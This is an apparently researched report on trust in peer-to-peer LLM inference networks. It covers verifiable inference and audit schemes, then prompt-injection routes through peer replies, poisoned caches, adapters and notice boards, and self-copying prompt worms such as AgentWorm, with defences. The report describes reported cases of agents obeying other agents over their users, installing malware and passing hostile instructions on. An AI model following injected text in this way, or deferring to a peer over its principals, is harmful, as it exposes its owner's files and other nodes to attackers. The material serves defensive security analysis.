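FlashProve has the largest model but covers the least text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second, but that counts all the tokens a proof processes, most of which come before the answer. Solberg explains that the default proof verifies only the next token. A 300-token reply would therefore need 300 proofs, unless the user chooses a setting that checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve also requires the model to choose the most likely token every time. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is about 750 words of English, which is enough for a page of law but too short for most leases.

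Each FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-card time as running the model normally. This is still a large improvement over an earlier system, VerInf, which according to Anthropic took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

Sable's proofs are closer to what A needs, because they cover a complete reply, with a seed that the worker didn't choose. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MB, takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core and, by Solberg's estimate, costs 6.4 cents to produce. The proofs leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, but this matters little in a network where everyone can download the weights.

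Both systems prove a computation in whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary from one machine to the next. The worker therefore has to answer with a whole-number version of the model A asked for. A can be certain which model ran, but that model is slightly different from the original and somewhat worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the 16-bit original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher.

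The hardware is a greater obstacle for peers. FlashProve needs a graphics card with 80 GB of memory and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. B's owner has neither, and a volunteer who had both might not want to spend 40 to 90 times the normal effort on every request.

### Proving or inspecting a sample

Lim and Yong reduce the work by dividing the computation into blocks and having the worker prove only some of them. The worker commits to the numbers that pass between all the blocks before it learns which ones it must prove. In the 70-billion-parameter test, these were the first and last blocks plus three chosen at random from the other 161. A worker that cheats once, in exactly one of those 161 blocks, has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of being caught. If it repeats the same cheat, 37 independent checks have an even chance of catching it, and 160 have a 95% chance.

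The random choice of which blocks to prove also has to come from outside the worker. If it depends only on the worker's own commitments, the worker can alter a block, check which blocks it would have to prove, and keep trying until the altered block isn't among them. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Song accepts larger gaps. With the default settings, a worker can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose these limits because swapping the whole model makes nearly every part of the computation wrong. The limits are reasonable for catching workers who swap models to save money, but a worker who only changes a word, such as "three" to "six", stays far below them and passes.

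Anchuri and colleagues check a sample of the computation without requiring a full proof of any part. The worker commits to all its activations, and the verifier follows one random path from the output back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. This takes the worker milliseconds rather than minutes. It detects a model that behaves very differently from the one requested but can't prove that every step was correct.

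They also describe a version with two workers, at least one of which is assumed to be honest. If their answers differ, the verifier repeatedly halves the part of the computation they disagree about until a single step remains, then checks that step itself. But on an open network, F's owner could run both workers and have them give the same wrong answer.

### Checking the multiplications

In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the requester does more of the computation. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of activations x by a large table of weights M to get a new list, y = Mx. The worker does these multiplications, and the requester does the lighter steps in between.

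Checking one entry of y takes little work, but if y has 10,000 entries and one is wrong, checking 100 at random will miss it 99% of the time. Maverick therefore uses an error-correcting code, which turns y into a longer list in which one wrong entry in y changes many entries. If every error changed at least a fifth of the longer list, 100 random checks would miss it only about twice in ten billion attempts. To make these checks fast, someone must encode the weights beforehand. Anyone can verify that encoding, because the weights and the code are public.

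A laptop without a separate graphics card received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB card received 24 to 33, though neither machine could run the model itself. By contrast, Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove a single token of the same model without batching. Maverick also adds almost no load to the worker and barely changes the model, shifting its perplexity by at most 0.2%.

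Of all these methods, Maverick suits A best, because it gives a weak laptop strong evidence about the particular answer it receives. The tests used a connection of 1 gigabit per second between a university and data centres. Many home connections upload far more slowly, which matters because the worker has to send the results of its multiplications. The worker can also read the prompt. A second mode hides it but requires an exchange of messages for every multiplication, so it is practical only between machines with a very fast link. So far, only Maverick's designers have reported results.

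### Random audits and withheld pay

Lin and Zhang designed their Open Inference Market to make cheating unprofitable without verifying every answer. The market withholds a worker's pay for each job until the dispute period ends, and a worker caught cheating in an audit loses all the pay it is still owed.

The worker must not know in advance which jobs the market will audit, so it delivers its answer and signs a receipt before a new public random number appears. A hash of the receipt and that number determines whether an auditor checks the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the operator can't secretly exempt a friend's job from an audit.

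The rule for how often to audit needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the market audits a job.
- d is the probability that an audit of a dishonest job detects the cheating.
- B is the deposit the worker paid when it joined.
- E is the pay the market is still holding back.
- g is what the worker gains by cheating on the job.

A worker that cheats gains g for certain and loses B + E with probability p·d. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

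p·d·(B + E) ≥ g

This also holds over a long series of jobs, because the expected loss from each further attempt to cheat is at least as large as the gain. A worker that gets caught can return under a new key, but it starts again with no withheld pay, and the market audits it more often.

To turn this into a number, let r be the payment for one job and write the gain as g = γr, so that γ is the gain as a share of the payment. Lin and Zhang argue that γ is below 1 as long as honest work is profitable, since cheating can't save more than the work costs. They use γ = 1 to be cautious. If the worker does λ jobs a day and the market holds its pay for W days, then E settles at rλW. Without a deposit, the rule becomes

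p·rλW·d ≥ γr, or pλ ≥ γ/(dW)

The left side, pλ, is the number of audits per day. With γ = 1, d = 0.9 and W = 7, it has to be at least 0.16. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, which gives 0.32, or roughly one audit every three days. This rate doesn't depend on the number of jobs. A worker with 20,000 jobs a day needs no more audits than one with 200, because it also has 100 times as much to lose. Newcomers need more audits because they have almost nothing to lose. The market always audits their first two jobs, and they go through about 16 to 26 audits before their withheld pay reaches its full level.

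Auditors also make mistakes. Let f be the probability that an audit flags an honest job as dishonest. An honest worker then loses pfE per job on average, out of a payment of r. If it will put up with losing at most a share ε of its income this way, p can't be higher than εr/(fE). To deter cheats, p can't be lower than γr/(dE). A suitable p exists only if

f/d ≤ ε/γ

Holding back more pay can't make up for a poor auditor, because E cancels out. If workers accept a loss of 1%, an auditor with d = 0.9 must flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs.

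Karvonen and colleagues report most of their results at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly above that limit. A stricter threshold would probably make 4-bit weights only slightly harder to detect, since they stand out after 300 tokens. Subtler changes are harder to detect with so few audits. If a typical job has 300 tokens, one audit every three days would take between two and eight weeks to collect the 1,000 to 5,000 tokens needed to detect an 8-bit cache. By then the market would have paid out most of the earnings it could have withheld.

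### When the penalty doesn't deter

The formula assumes that workers care only about money and respond rationally to the odds. A volunteer on a network that pays nothing has no earnings to forfeit. Losing SwarmLLM's credits wouldn't deter anyone either, because they don't yet buy better service. The formula also doesn't apply to errors caused by software bugs, because the worker didn't choose to make them.

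Even for workers who do, γ may exceed 1. Lin and Zhang run an early version of the market, called BeeNet, whose published prices would pay the owner of a graphics card $0.056 per million tokens. They estimate that a card serving one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity per million tokens. An honest worker would then lose money, and a cheater can save more than it is paid. This makes γ about 1.4, so the market needs 40% more audits. The electricity estimate falls to $0.019 if the card can process many requests together.

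The auditors also have to be independent of the workers. If F's owner ran half of the auditors and they approved all of F's work, d would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The market would then need twice as many audits and would work with only half as many false flags. Hostile auditors could also flag F's honest rivals, which would raise f. Lin and Zhang list the absence of collusion as a precondition. They let a single operator perform the audits at first and pass them to the participants later, so everybody has to trust that operator until then.

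The most serious weakness is the assumption that a cheater gains no more than the price of the job. That is reasonable for someone who cheats to save electricity, but not for someone who wants a particular person to believe something false. Suppose F's owner rents a home to A's owner and stands to gain $500 if the tenant gives notice too late. A worker that serves 2,000 replies of 300 tokens a day at BeeNet's prices earns about 3.4 cents daily, so the market is holding about 24 cents of its pay. Even if the market audited every job, the landlord would expect to lose only about 21 cents. To deter him, the market would have to audit every job and require a deposit of about $555 from every worker, but Lin and Zhang designed it for people who have one graphics card and no capital.

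The audit also comes after A's owner has read the answer, and a fine a few days later can't undo a missed deadline. For an answer that matters this much, A needs evidence about that reply before anyone acts on it. Unlike random audits, Maverick or a proof of the whole reply can provide that evidence.

### Correct runs with wrong answers

All these methods compare E's output with what a certain model would produce, so they can't detect that model's mistakes about the law. If the statute requires two months' notice and the model misreads it as three, an honest worker returns "three". Its Token-DiFR score is zero, its proof passes, and an auditor who replays the job gets the same wrong number, while a worker that secretly used another model might have given the right one by luck.

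The same applies to the model's input. Song states that FlashProve-Next doesn't protect against false information from external tools. If the page A sent is out of date, or contains a hidden instruction that the model follows, every step of the computation is still correct. A's owner can only find out whether the notice period is right by looking it up in the current statute.

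## How far to trust the text a peer sends

A's owner can find out whether E's notice period is right by checking the current statute, but that doesn't help when the reply also contains an instruction. For any text from a peer, the owner has three separate questions: whether it really came from that peer, whether it is true, and whether A's agent should follow any instructions in it.

A friend's reply can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose A asks B for the notice period, and B's agent looks it up on the web. One page it opens contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant to end its answer with a command that supposedly downloads the latest version of the law. B's model gives the right notice period and adds the command. B's software signs the reply, so A can verify that it came from B, and a replay would match too. If A's agent then runs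 the command, it installs whatever the page's author wanted, although B's owner did nothing dishonest and A never opened the page.

### Instructions and material in one context window

A's software gives its model one long sequence of tokens: the standing instructions, the owner's request, the conversation so far and then B's reply. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) writes an agent's next step as

y = F(q, C)

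Here q is the user's request, C is everything that comes from outside, such as tool results, and F is the agent that processes both. Special markers show where each part of the sequence begins, and models learn in training to give the user's part more weight. But this is only a tendency, and any token in C can still affect the next tool call. An ordinary language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, while database software avoids a similar problem by sending commands and values separately, so a customer's name can't run as a command.

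*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested instructions in software project documentation and found that models from four families consistently followed them. It attributes this to how developers design instruction-following agents, not to a bug.

A's agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because some are needed for the task. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message that asks the user to confirm something by entering a code from their inbox. An official page on tenancy law might include an instruction to give notice on a particular form. The agent has to work out which instructions serve its owner's request, and attackers disguise theirs as ones that do.

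### Whether models defer to other agents

Peer-to-peer networks would be especially vulnerable if models obeyed other agents more readily than they obeyed people or web pages. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models by trying to get each one to install malware on a virtual machine. The instruction arrived directly in the prompt, in a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models installed the malware at least once when the instruction was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a document (all but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models), and all 18 when it came from another agent.

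These totals are a poor measure of how often the attack works. A model counted as vulnerable if one run out of up to 18 succeeded, so if the attack worked on a model 5% of the time, that model could have a 60% chance of being counted. The totals for the prompt and the other agent also differ by only one model. More importantly, the receiving agent's only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions, and it had a terminal to do this. The test shows that models obey an agent that the developer has put in charge of them, but a peer on an open network has that position only if A's software gives it one.

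In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models complied when given 49 harmful tasks, such as writing a program to scan a network before a break-in. Each model first worked alone. In the second test, a principal agent could pass the work to a subordinate running the same model, and in the third, the subordinate also had tools.

| Model | Alone: completed the harmful task | Pair: subordinate completed its instructions | Pair with tools: made a malicious tool call |
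|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen became far more compliant in pairs, while Claude became less so. The middle column counts subordinates that completed their instructions, even if the principal had already rewritten the task. GPT-5's principal passed on clearly harmful instructions in only 2% of tasks and safer versions in 69%, so some of the 36.7% may be harmless work. Ying and colleagues instead conclude that the rewriting often left the harm in. The last column avoids this problem, but they did not test a single agent with tools for comparison. They also pressured the principals to finish. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's rate in the middle column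 fell to 46.9%.

Missing context may explain some of this compliance better than deference does. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a model that operates a computer through its screen refused when it worked alone but almost never when another agent had split the task into steps. The paper's hypothesis is that the separate steps hide the purpose of the whole task. A worker that receives one step of a stranger's job also lacks that context.

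Other experiments found less compliance. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to get a secret out of agents in a group chat mostly failed, and when one agent revealed it, the other two didn't repeat it. In a system where one agent coordinated several others, a prompt failed in all five trials but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

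*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave four models yes/no questions with answers attributed to friends, experts or other language models, and concluded that answers attributed to human experts influenced them more than those attributed to other models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found no stable preference either way. Both papers study which sources models believe, not whose commands they follow, but neither supports the idea that models generally defer to other agents. The large effects appear when software puts one agent in charge of another.

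Whether a model follows an injected instruction also depends on when the text arrives. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction in 12 of 20 trials when it came with the first tool result, in 2 of 20 with the third, and in none with the fourth or fifth. A peer's answer at the start of a job may therefore be riskier than the same answer near the end.

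The label attached to a text also affects whether a model relies on it, and on an open network each node writes its own label. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrating agent consulted up to four others, one of which had a risky goal. Labels showed which agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. When Mao and colleagues reversed these labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. When another agent had contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 systems.

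### Mesh LLM's second opinions

Mesh LLM can put a peer's text into a model's context without the user asking. According to Block's README, a small model that is uncertain "races two peers" for a second opinion, and the program adds the winner's answer to the model's context. The caller gets one ordinary response, with no sign that other models took part.

In the Conffab talk, the developer says that the program watches for signals such as a jump in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

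H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If the model gives "three" a probability of 90% and "two" 10%, H is 0.47 bits. At 50% each, it is 1 bit. When H jumps, the program pauses the model and has another node check its work. Because H measures uncertainty rather than error, misreading the statute with 99% confidence won't trigger a check, but choosing between two equally good phrasings might.

Suppose A's small model is uncertain between "three" and "two", and the mesh consults E and F. The README calls this a race, so the faster peer presumably wins. F could win by returning a prewritten paragraph without running a model. That paragraph would then be in the context of A's model, where it may change the answer or add a command. A's owner would think the reply came entirely from their own laptop. Consulting E and F may also override A's choice of data tier, because they need at least part of the prompt to answer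 it.

A model depends even more on a peer when the input is an image. If the model can't process images, Mesh LLM gets a caption from a vision model elsewhere on the mesh, and the first model answers from that caption. If a user sent a photo of the lease, the first model would have only the peer's description of it.

The caller doesn't learn that a consultation took place, which nodes and models took part, what they wrote, or what the first model would have answered without them. This also makes ratings and audits less reliable. If consulting F makes B's answer worse, A's owner lowers B's rating instead of F's. If an auditor replays B's job from the original prompt, the text may not match, and B will appear to have cheated even if it was honest.

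To restore this information, each reply could come with a signed record of the peers consulted, the models they claimed to run, their exact answers, each signed by its author, and where the program inserted the text. An auditor could then replay the job with F's paragraph included, and A could rate F for what F wrote. The record still wouldn't show which source a sentence came from, because the model combines everything in its context. A cautious program would therefore give the whole reply the permissions of the least trusted source in the record, so if B's model had read F's text, A would give B's reply no more permissions than F's.

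### Notice boards

The sample Mesh LLM configuration in Block's README turns on a plugin called "blackboard". In AI research, a blackboard is a shared space where programs post partial results for others to use. Unlike a reply, a post may reach an agent that did not request it. F could post a tip about tenancy forms today, and A's agent might read it next week while working on something else, after F has gone offline.

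A signature shows which key published a post, but agents can obscure the original source by rewriting one another's posts. If C's agent summarises F's tip and publishes the summary under C's key, A sees F's advice under the name of a friend, C. The board could prevent this by requiring each summary to link to the signed originals, so that A can apply the least-trusted-source rule. Posts also need an expiry date, because an attacker can resend an old message whose signature is still valid. SwarmLLM rejects gossip messages more than five minutes old for this reason, though a board for people who work on different days would need a longer limit.

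### Cached state and model files

SwarmLLM nodes can also exchange parts of a model's cache of intermediate results. If two requests start with the same long passage, such as a statute, one node can fetch the other's cache for that passage instead of recomputing it. Nobody can read the cache as text, so A's owner or a filter can't search it for a suspicious line as they could with a text message.

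By default, SwarmLLM fetches caches only from peers with a trust score of at least 0.5. New peers start at 0.5, so the rule excludes only those that have lost points. The receiving node then verifies a hash and checks for invalid numbers. The hash can show that the data arrived unaltered, but not that a model computed it from the right text. F could add an instruction to the statute, compute a cache from the altered version and offer it as the cache for the genuine one. A's model would then continue as if the instruction were in the prompt. This attack is hypothetical, but the documented checks wouldn't stop it.

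A could recompute the whole cache and compare the two, but then fetching it would save no work. Recomputing only a few random positions would take less work but might miss a small change. Setting the minimum score to 2.0 turns the feature off, and the only drawback is that A waits longer for its answers.

SwarmLLM nodes also send one another pieces of models, while Mesh LLM nodes download theirs from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. If A gets a model file from a peer, it can compare the file's hash with the one the model's developer published, as long as it doesn't get the published hash from the same peer. If the hashes match, A has the developer's file, but the model could still have a backdoor that changes its behavior only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt.

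Adapters, small files of extra weights that specialise a model for a task, are harder to check. A friend's homemade "lease adapter" has no other publisher, so A has no independent hash to compare it with. Testing it on 100 leases won't reveal a trigger phrase that none of them contains. Files in some older formats can also run code when opened. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, is meant to hold only data, but that data includes the template that wraps each prompt. An attacker could hide an instruction there, though A's owner can at least read the template.

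### Defences and their costs

The defence with the least overhead is to put B's reply between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as material, not instructions. The markers should be random, or F could write the closing marker itself and continue as if it were the user. This adds only a few tokens, but it works only if the model follows the rule. Ying and colleagues tested a related measure, a prompt telling the subordinate to decline clearly harmful requests. The share of tasks that DeepSeek's subordinate completed fell only from 78% to 67%, and GPT-5's rose from 37% to 39%.

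*You Told Me to Do It* proposes ranking text by its source, much as an operating system gives programs different privileges. A downloaded document would then carry less weight than the user's request. This works only if the source label stays with the text when another agent summarises it. It is less clear whether the model itself should see the label. Mao and colleagues tested three measures with one model, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. The table gives the results in that order, and a higher harm score is worse.

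| Measure | Harm at the end of the task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 / 16.7 / 20.6 | 153 / 285 / 132 |
| Hide the agents' identities | 18.1 / 14.4 / 22.1 | 270 / 287 / 160 |
| Prove that the identities are genuine | 24.1 / 16.9 / 23.4 | 266 / 269 / 139 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 / 17.7 / 21.6 | 341 / 370 / 187 |

Proving identities increased the final harm in all three programs, though only trivially in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the proof making a risky agent's label more credible. Hiding identities improved 20 of their 24 measurements, but final harm fell in only one program. This is weak evidence because they tested only one model, but it suggests giving the labels to the software that enforces permissions and keeping names out of the model's context.

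A narrow message format prevents some injections. A could require B to send a number of months from 1 to 24 and a clause number instead of a paragraph, and have ordinary software reject anything else. A number in that range can't contain a command. A free-text field would remove this protection, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work in which fields of structured responses carried instructions in plain language. But B can't mention an exception that the format's designer didn't foresee, and the number may still be wrong.

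If A needs the full text, a separate model without tools can read it and fill in those fields. On a small laptop this can be the same model, run again with its tools turned off, which mostly just takes extra time. But turning off the tools isn't enough if the model reading the text can still send free text to an agent that has them. In Lupinacci and colleagues' test, the agent that read the poisoned document had no terminal, so it passed the command to an agent that did.

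These measures make a harmful tool call less likely, and permissions enforced outside the model limit what such a call can do. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a fake news headline, and all three sold their entire holding of a stock. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided the same way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits, which worked without consulting a model, prevented the crash. None of the seven code releases they examined enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. None of the 15 designs they reviewed both recorded where news came from and checked it against other sources.

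Their market was a simulation, but the same kind of limit works on a laptop. If A's agent runs in a sandbox that can reach only the lease folder, the command from the hostile page can't read A's passwords, even if the model tries to run it. The sandbox will also block some legitimate work that A's owner didn't plan for.

A's software can ask the owner before taking an action that A can't undo. Mao and colleagues found that timing matters. In runs where the orchestrator had consulted all four agents and received contradicting evidence, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before its first action, and in 56.5% when it corrected itself afterwards. The approval window should show the exact command, file or recipient, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may also write a misleading summary of the action. People who get 50 requests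 a day will soon approve them without reading, so A should ask only about actions with serious consequences.

### Permissions for node A

A single trust score can't express these differences. B might deserve 0.95 for its knowledge of tenancy law, but that is no reason to let its text run commands on A. Deciding access by membership alone, as Block's Buzz does, is convenient for a small team, but A still needs separate rules for what its agent may do with a member's text. These could be:

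| Action | Text from B, C or D | Text from E or F |
|---|---|---|
| Show the text to A's owner with its source | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use a claim in a draft | Allowed, with the source marked | Only after checking the statute or another original source |
| Open a link | Only to sites on A's list | Only to sites on A's list |
| Read another file on A | Only files that A's owner chose for this task | Blocked |
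| Send a message or document | Owner approves the content and recipient | Blocked |
| Run a command, change a file or make a payment | Owner approves the exact action | Blocked |
| Load a cache | Blocked | Blocked |
| Load a model file | Only if the hash matches the developer's | Only if the hash matches the developer's |
| Load an adapter | Only into a model without tools | Blocked |

A's software, not its model, should enforce the table. Commands run inside the sandbox even after the owner approves them. A chooses the column based on every source that contributed to the reply, whichever node signed it. If B's record includes an unknown web page or an opinion from F, A uses the right-hand column. A therefore blocks the command from the hostile page without asking its owner. A also uses the right-hand column if B sends no record, because it can't rule out such a source.

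This will sometimes be inconvenient. If B's owner recommends a good program for filling in tenancy forms, A's agent may not be able to install it, and A's owner will then have to do so by hand.

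## How harmful instructions and faults spread between nodes

Permission rules keep a stranger's command from running on A, but A's agent can still repeat the command to C, whose owner may have set no such rules. A harmful instruction or fault propagates when a node it has altered passes it on. Text from F that only makes A's agent delete a file attacks one node. If the text also makes A's agent send a copy of the text to C, and C's agent sends one to D, the attack continues even after F goes offline.

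Hostile instructions spread from node to node because they include an order to repeat them. Nodes also repeat honest errors without being told to, because the errors look like useful information. For example, one node may put a wrong notice period in a summary that another node then quotes. Models can also acquire traits, such as a preference or a hidden trigger, by training on text that another model wrote, even when nobody can find the trait in the text.

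### A simple epidemic model

The simplest model of an epidemic multiplies two numbers:

R = k × p

If an affected node contacts k peers, and each contact has a chance p of affecting the peer, the node affects R = kp others on average. With k = 4 and p = 0.3, R is 1.2. A hundred affected nodes then affect 120 others, which affect 144 more, and the spread grows until few unaffected nodes remain. If half the nodes are immune, R falls to 0.6, and an outbreak that starts at one node reaches an average of 2.5 nodes, including the first, before it dies out.

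An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. In the first example, the original node has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of affecting none of its four contacts. If the contacts are independent, about 60% of outbreaks that start at one node die out by chance while still small.

The model leaves out the shape of the network. Six friends who all talk to one another soon run out of new contacts, while a post on a shared notice board can reach every reader at once. Wang and Saxena calculate from published test results that one compromised agent can start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if they all run the frontier model that best resisted hidden instructions in the LivePI test. With k = 10, any p above 10% is enough for an outbreak.

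The model also includes only one attempt per contact. If A's agent refuses a hostile request 70% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66% of the time. The model also uses the same p for every node, although text that works on one language model may fail on another. A diverse mix of language models would slow an outbreak, but the exposed Ollama servers in SentinelLABS's survey had little diversity.

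### The first self-copying prompts

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2024, researchers built equivalents for language models. Morris II spread through email assistants that looked up old emails when writing new ones, so a poisoned email could end up in a reply. Prompt Infection spread through the messages that agents in one system sent each other. Agent Smith used an altered image that spread through a simulated population of agents as they interacted in pairs. Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that Morris II and Prompt Infection worked only in particular applications and did not persist between sessions.

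### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single message could start a lasting outbreak among OpenClaw agents. The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine, each with its own settings and no shared files, so the agents could reach one another only through a simulated chat channel. The hostile text arrived through a web page, an add-on that another agent recommended, or a direct message. The researchers combined these three routes with three kinds of harmful action and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials.

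In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect another, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. A trial counted as a success only if the infecting text stayed with the new agent after a restart, the harmful action ran, and the new agent then passed the text on during a routine conversation. All three happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
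|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

How often attacks succeeded depended heavily on the route. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and direct messages, but 90% of those through add-ons succeeded. Retrying helped the attacker, though less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. The success rate against Kimi K2.5 rose from 22% on one attempt to 40% after three. Independent attempts would have raised it to 53%, so some of the model's refusals held when the attack was repeated.

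Zhang and colleagues also started 90 chains of up to five hops each. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Add-ons and web pages deliver identical copies, but each agent's model rewrote the direct messages. The instructions in them became vaguer with each hop, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. Unless stated otherwise, the tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the model on which attacks succeeded most often, so chains on the other models would probably be shorter.

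They then tried several defences on four of the models. Adding general warnings to the agent's standing instructions reduced the success rate from 65% to 55%, and the strictest warnings they found in public use reduced it to 37%. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped every harmful action, but 75% of agents still kept the hostile text and 70% passed it on. Only OpenClaw's sandbox, which discards an agent's changes at the end of each session, stopped all three stages.

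Hardly anyone seems to sandbox OpenClaw agents or restrict their commands. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for published OpenClaw settings and found 14 active deployments and 36 backups. None had turned on the sandbox or restricted commands. Most of the backups (29 of 36) required a login, but that doesn't help when hostile text arrives in a channel the agent already reads. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and even in a random sample, 0 out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Inconvenience may be part of the reason people leave these protections off. One user reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version.

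Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with additional security checks, has the same weakness as OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the attack to those checks, but it then succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw.

Zhang and colleagues project how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents that each contact five others per round. In the first round, each infected agent would infect an average of 4.2 others if all the agents ran MiniMax-M2.5, and 2.0 if they ran Kimi K2.5. Even with Kimi, about 95% of agents would end up infected if owners cleaned only 5% of the infected ones each round. The projection assumes that agents meet at random and that the success rates from the test apply everywhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that busy channels, observant users and varied settings would slow a real outbreak.

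### A worm that crossed between programs

Zha and Wang tested whether the same attack could move between three agent programs, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes. Their software found 31 places in the programs' source code where an agent saves text and later gives it back to its model. They also used language models to write hostile text that keeps its meaning when an agent summarises it, since rewriting had shortened AgentWorm's direct-message chains. The text infected three agents in a row within each program, and three in a chain that crossed between programs, with no human action after the first message.

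The evidence is thinner than for AgentWorm. Zha and Wang report that every attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two fairly old and small models, but they don't give the number of attacks. They also withhold the text they used.

Their defence starts from the order of events that a lasting worm needs. For some file f,

W(f) → R(f) → A

W is the moment the agent saves outside text in f, R is a later moment when its model reads f, and A is a risky action that follows, such as running a command or messaging another agent. The defence breaks this sequence at a different point for each kind of material:

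- The agent can't change its own core settings while it is running.
- It can save outside text in ordinary files, and other programs can process those files, but the text can't return to a model that still has risky permissions.
- Long-term memory accepts only entries in a fixed format, which software outside the model checks.
- The model may read new text from outside, but it then loses its risky permissions until somebody resets it or a check outside the model clears the text.

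Zha and Wang prove that hostile text cannot complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the software controls every such read and every risky action, that its labels survive restarts, and that anything a model writes after reading outside text also counts as outside text. In their tests on one of the three programs, the defence blocked every attack.

They say ordinary work continued as before but give no measurements. The last rule would be a serious restriction in a peer-to-peer network, because after reading an answer from B, A's agent couldn't send C a message without approval. The owner of an agent that mostly talks to other agents would have to approve messages all day or turn the rule off.

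A test by Zha and Wang also qualifies AgentWorm's result with the sandbox. When they stopped an agent from saving files, the hostile text no longer lasted, but the agent could still pass it on. A sandbox that only discards saved changes may therefore still let a message travel through several agents while their sessions are open.

### Networks that exchange only answers

Both worm studies tested agents that read one another's messages, save text and use tools. Nodes that exchange only prompts and answers lack most of these abilities. Suppose F sends A an answer containing hostile text. A passes the text to B only if a later request includes it, for example as part of the conversation so far. B's model may then give a bad answer. But if that model has no tools and B's software deletes the request afterwards, B contacts no node except A, which already has the text. For a worker like B, k is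 therefore zero, and the text can't start a chain there whatever the attack's success rate (63% in AgentWorm).

Some features make k positive again. Through Mesh LLM's second opinions, F's text can end up in an answer that B sends to C, and a notice board carries posts from one agent to many others. A cache that one node computes and others reuse could have the same effect. If the nodes also run agents such as goose or OpenClaw, and these agents can message one another, the worm experiments apply fairly directly.

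Nodes may also have connections that their owners don't know about. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined programs that test many agents at once, each supposedly isolated from the others. One program, mini-SWE-agent, puts each agent in a separate container, but with the default settings, Wu and colleagues could still send data from one container to another over a shared internal network. A second program, Harbor, gave each container its own network and blocked the transfer.

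### Outbreaks without an attacker

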